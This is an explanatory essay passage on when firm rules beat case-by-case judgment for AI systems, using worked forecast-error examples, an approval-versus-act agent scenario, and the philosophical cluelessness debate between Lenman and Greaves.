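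Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, mostly explains reasons and leaves decisions to the model's judgment, but it keeps some firm rules for especially high-stakes cases.

Choosing a firm rule also requires prediction, so whether poor prediction favors a firm rule depends on the kind of error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precaution has an average benefit of 1 per case, with a standard deviation of 1 between cases, so it does harm in about 16% of them. A developer could use the average forecast to set a rule of always or never taking the precaution, or the system could take it whenever the forecast for that case is positive. The table gives the average benefit per case, assuming normal distributions.

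| Random error in each forecast (standard deviation) | Error shared by all forecasts | Firm rule | Case by case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 3 | none | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 0.50 |

When forecasts are accurate, deciding case by case is slightly better because the system can skip the precaution where it does harm. When random errors are large, the firm rule is better because it is based on the average forecast, in which those errors cancel. But if every forecast is also too low by 2, the average forecast becomes −1, and the developer forbids a precaution that helps on average. Deciding case by case then does better because random errors sometimes lead the system to the right choice.

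Firm rules therefore protect against random errors in individual cases but can make a shared error worse. Misspecification is often a shared error, as when a simulated user is too attentive in every conversation. The protection against random errors assumes that, without a firm rule, the system would take each forecast at face value. If it instead pulled noisy forecasts towards the average, as Smith and Winkler recommend, it would do about as well as the firm rule.

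A stronger reason for firm rules is that a developer can check them. A fixed rule produces many similar cases, so the developer can compare the forecast with real results and correct an error common to those cases. Case-by-case decisions are harder to check because the reasons may differ each time.

Firm rules also make sense when the possible loss is enormous and the gain from an exception is small. Suppose an action gains 1 but could cause a loss of a million, and the developer thinks the probability of disaster is equally likely to be one in a thousand, one in 100,000 or one in ten million. The expected loss is about 337, so a ban is far better. These estimates could be far off without changing that conclusion.

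Even this argument requires predicting that obeying the ban won't cause a comparable disaster. An agent that must wait for approval before disconnecting a server could let an attack spread while the responsible person is asleep. The developer has to simulate cases where the rule prevents a useful action as well as cases where it prevents harm.

### Cluelessness about distant consequences

A simulation leaves out most of what follows from a rule. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that this kind of ignorance undermines consequentialism altogether. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out his argument. Many important actions affect which people will exist, and many trivial actions help cause those important ones. The effects of both kinds of action spread through everything those people and their descendants do. The consequences we can foresee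 are therefore a tiny part of the total and give us little reason to prefer one action to another.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, accepts that we can't know which of two actions will turn out better. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which children they conceive. These effects don't fade with time or reliably cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects each add or subtract 1 at random, the total is typically about 80 above or below zero, which could easily outweigh a foreseeable benefit of 1.

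Greaves replies that a decision should depend on expected consequences, not actual ones. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking past. If we have no more reason to link the tyrant to one choice than to the other, we should give the two possibilities equal probability. They then cancel out when we compare expected values, so the choice depends on the foreseeable effects.

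*Clues for Consequentialists* gives a different, statistical reply to Lenman. It argues that we have good reason to believe certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and that we can recommend strategies that follow them. This supports judging rules rather than single acts, since a rule is a pattern of action.

Greaves's reply doesn't cover what she calls complex cluelessness, where we have specific reasons pointing in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. For example, "Ask first" might teach people to approve whatever an AI system proposes, or it might keep them in the habit of supervising it. These possibilities don't mirror each other as the two imagined tyrants do, so a developer can't assume that they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would leave more of Lenman's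 objection unanswered.

Lenman also objected to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any possibility. The probabilities it assigns can depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Greaves gives the example of an unseen book. If the options are "red" and "not red", the chance of red is one half, but if each colour is a separate option, it is much lower. Greaves thinks this problem is less damaging than Lenman supposes, partly because some ways of dividing the possibilities are clearly more natural than others.

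The ask-or-act calculation relied on the same principle when it treated all values of q from 0.3 to 0.9 as equally likely. A developer could instead describe users by the number of destructive steps they miss for each one they catch. The same range then runs from 1/9 to 7/3. If all values of this ratio are equally likely, the average q falls from 60% to 49% and the expected loss of "ask first" rises from 1.8 to 2.01, which makes "act" very slightly better. Neither description of the users is obviously more natural, so the developer would need observations of real users to decide between the rules.
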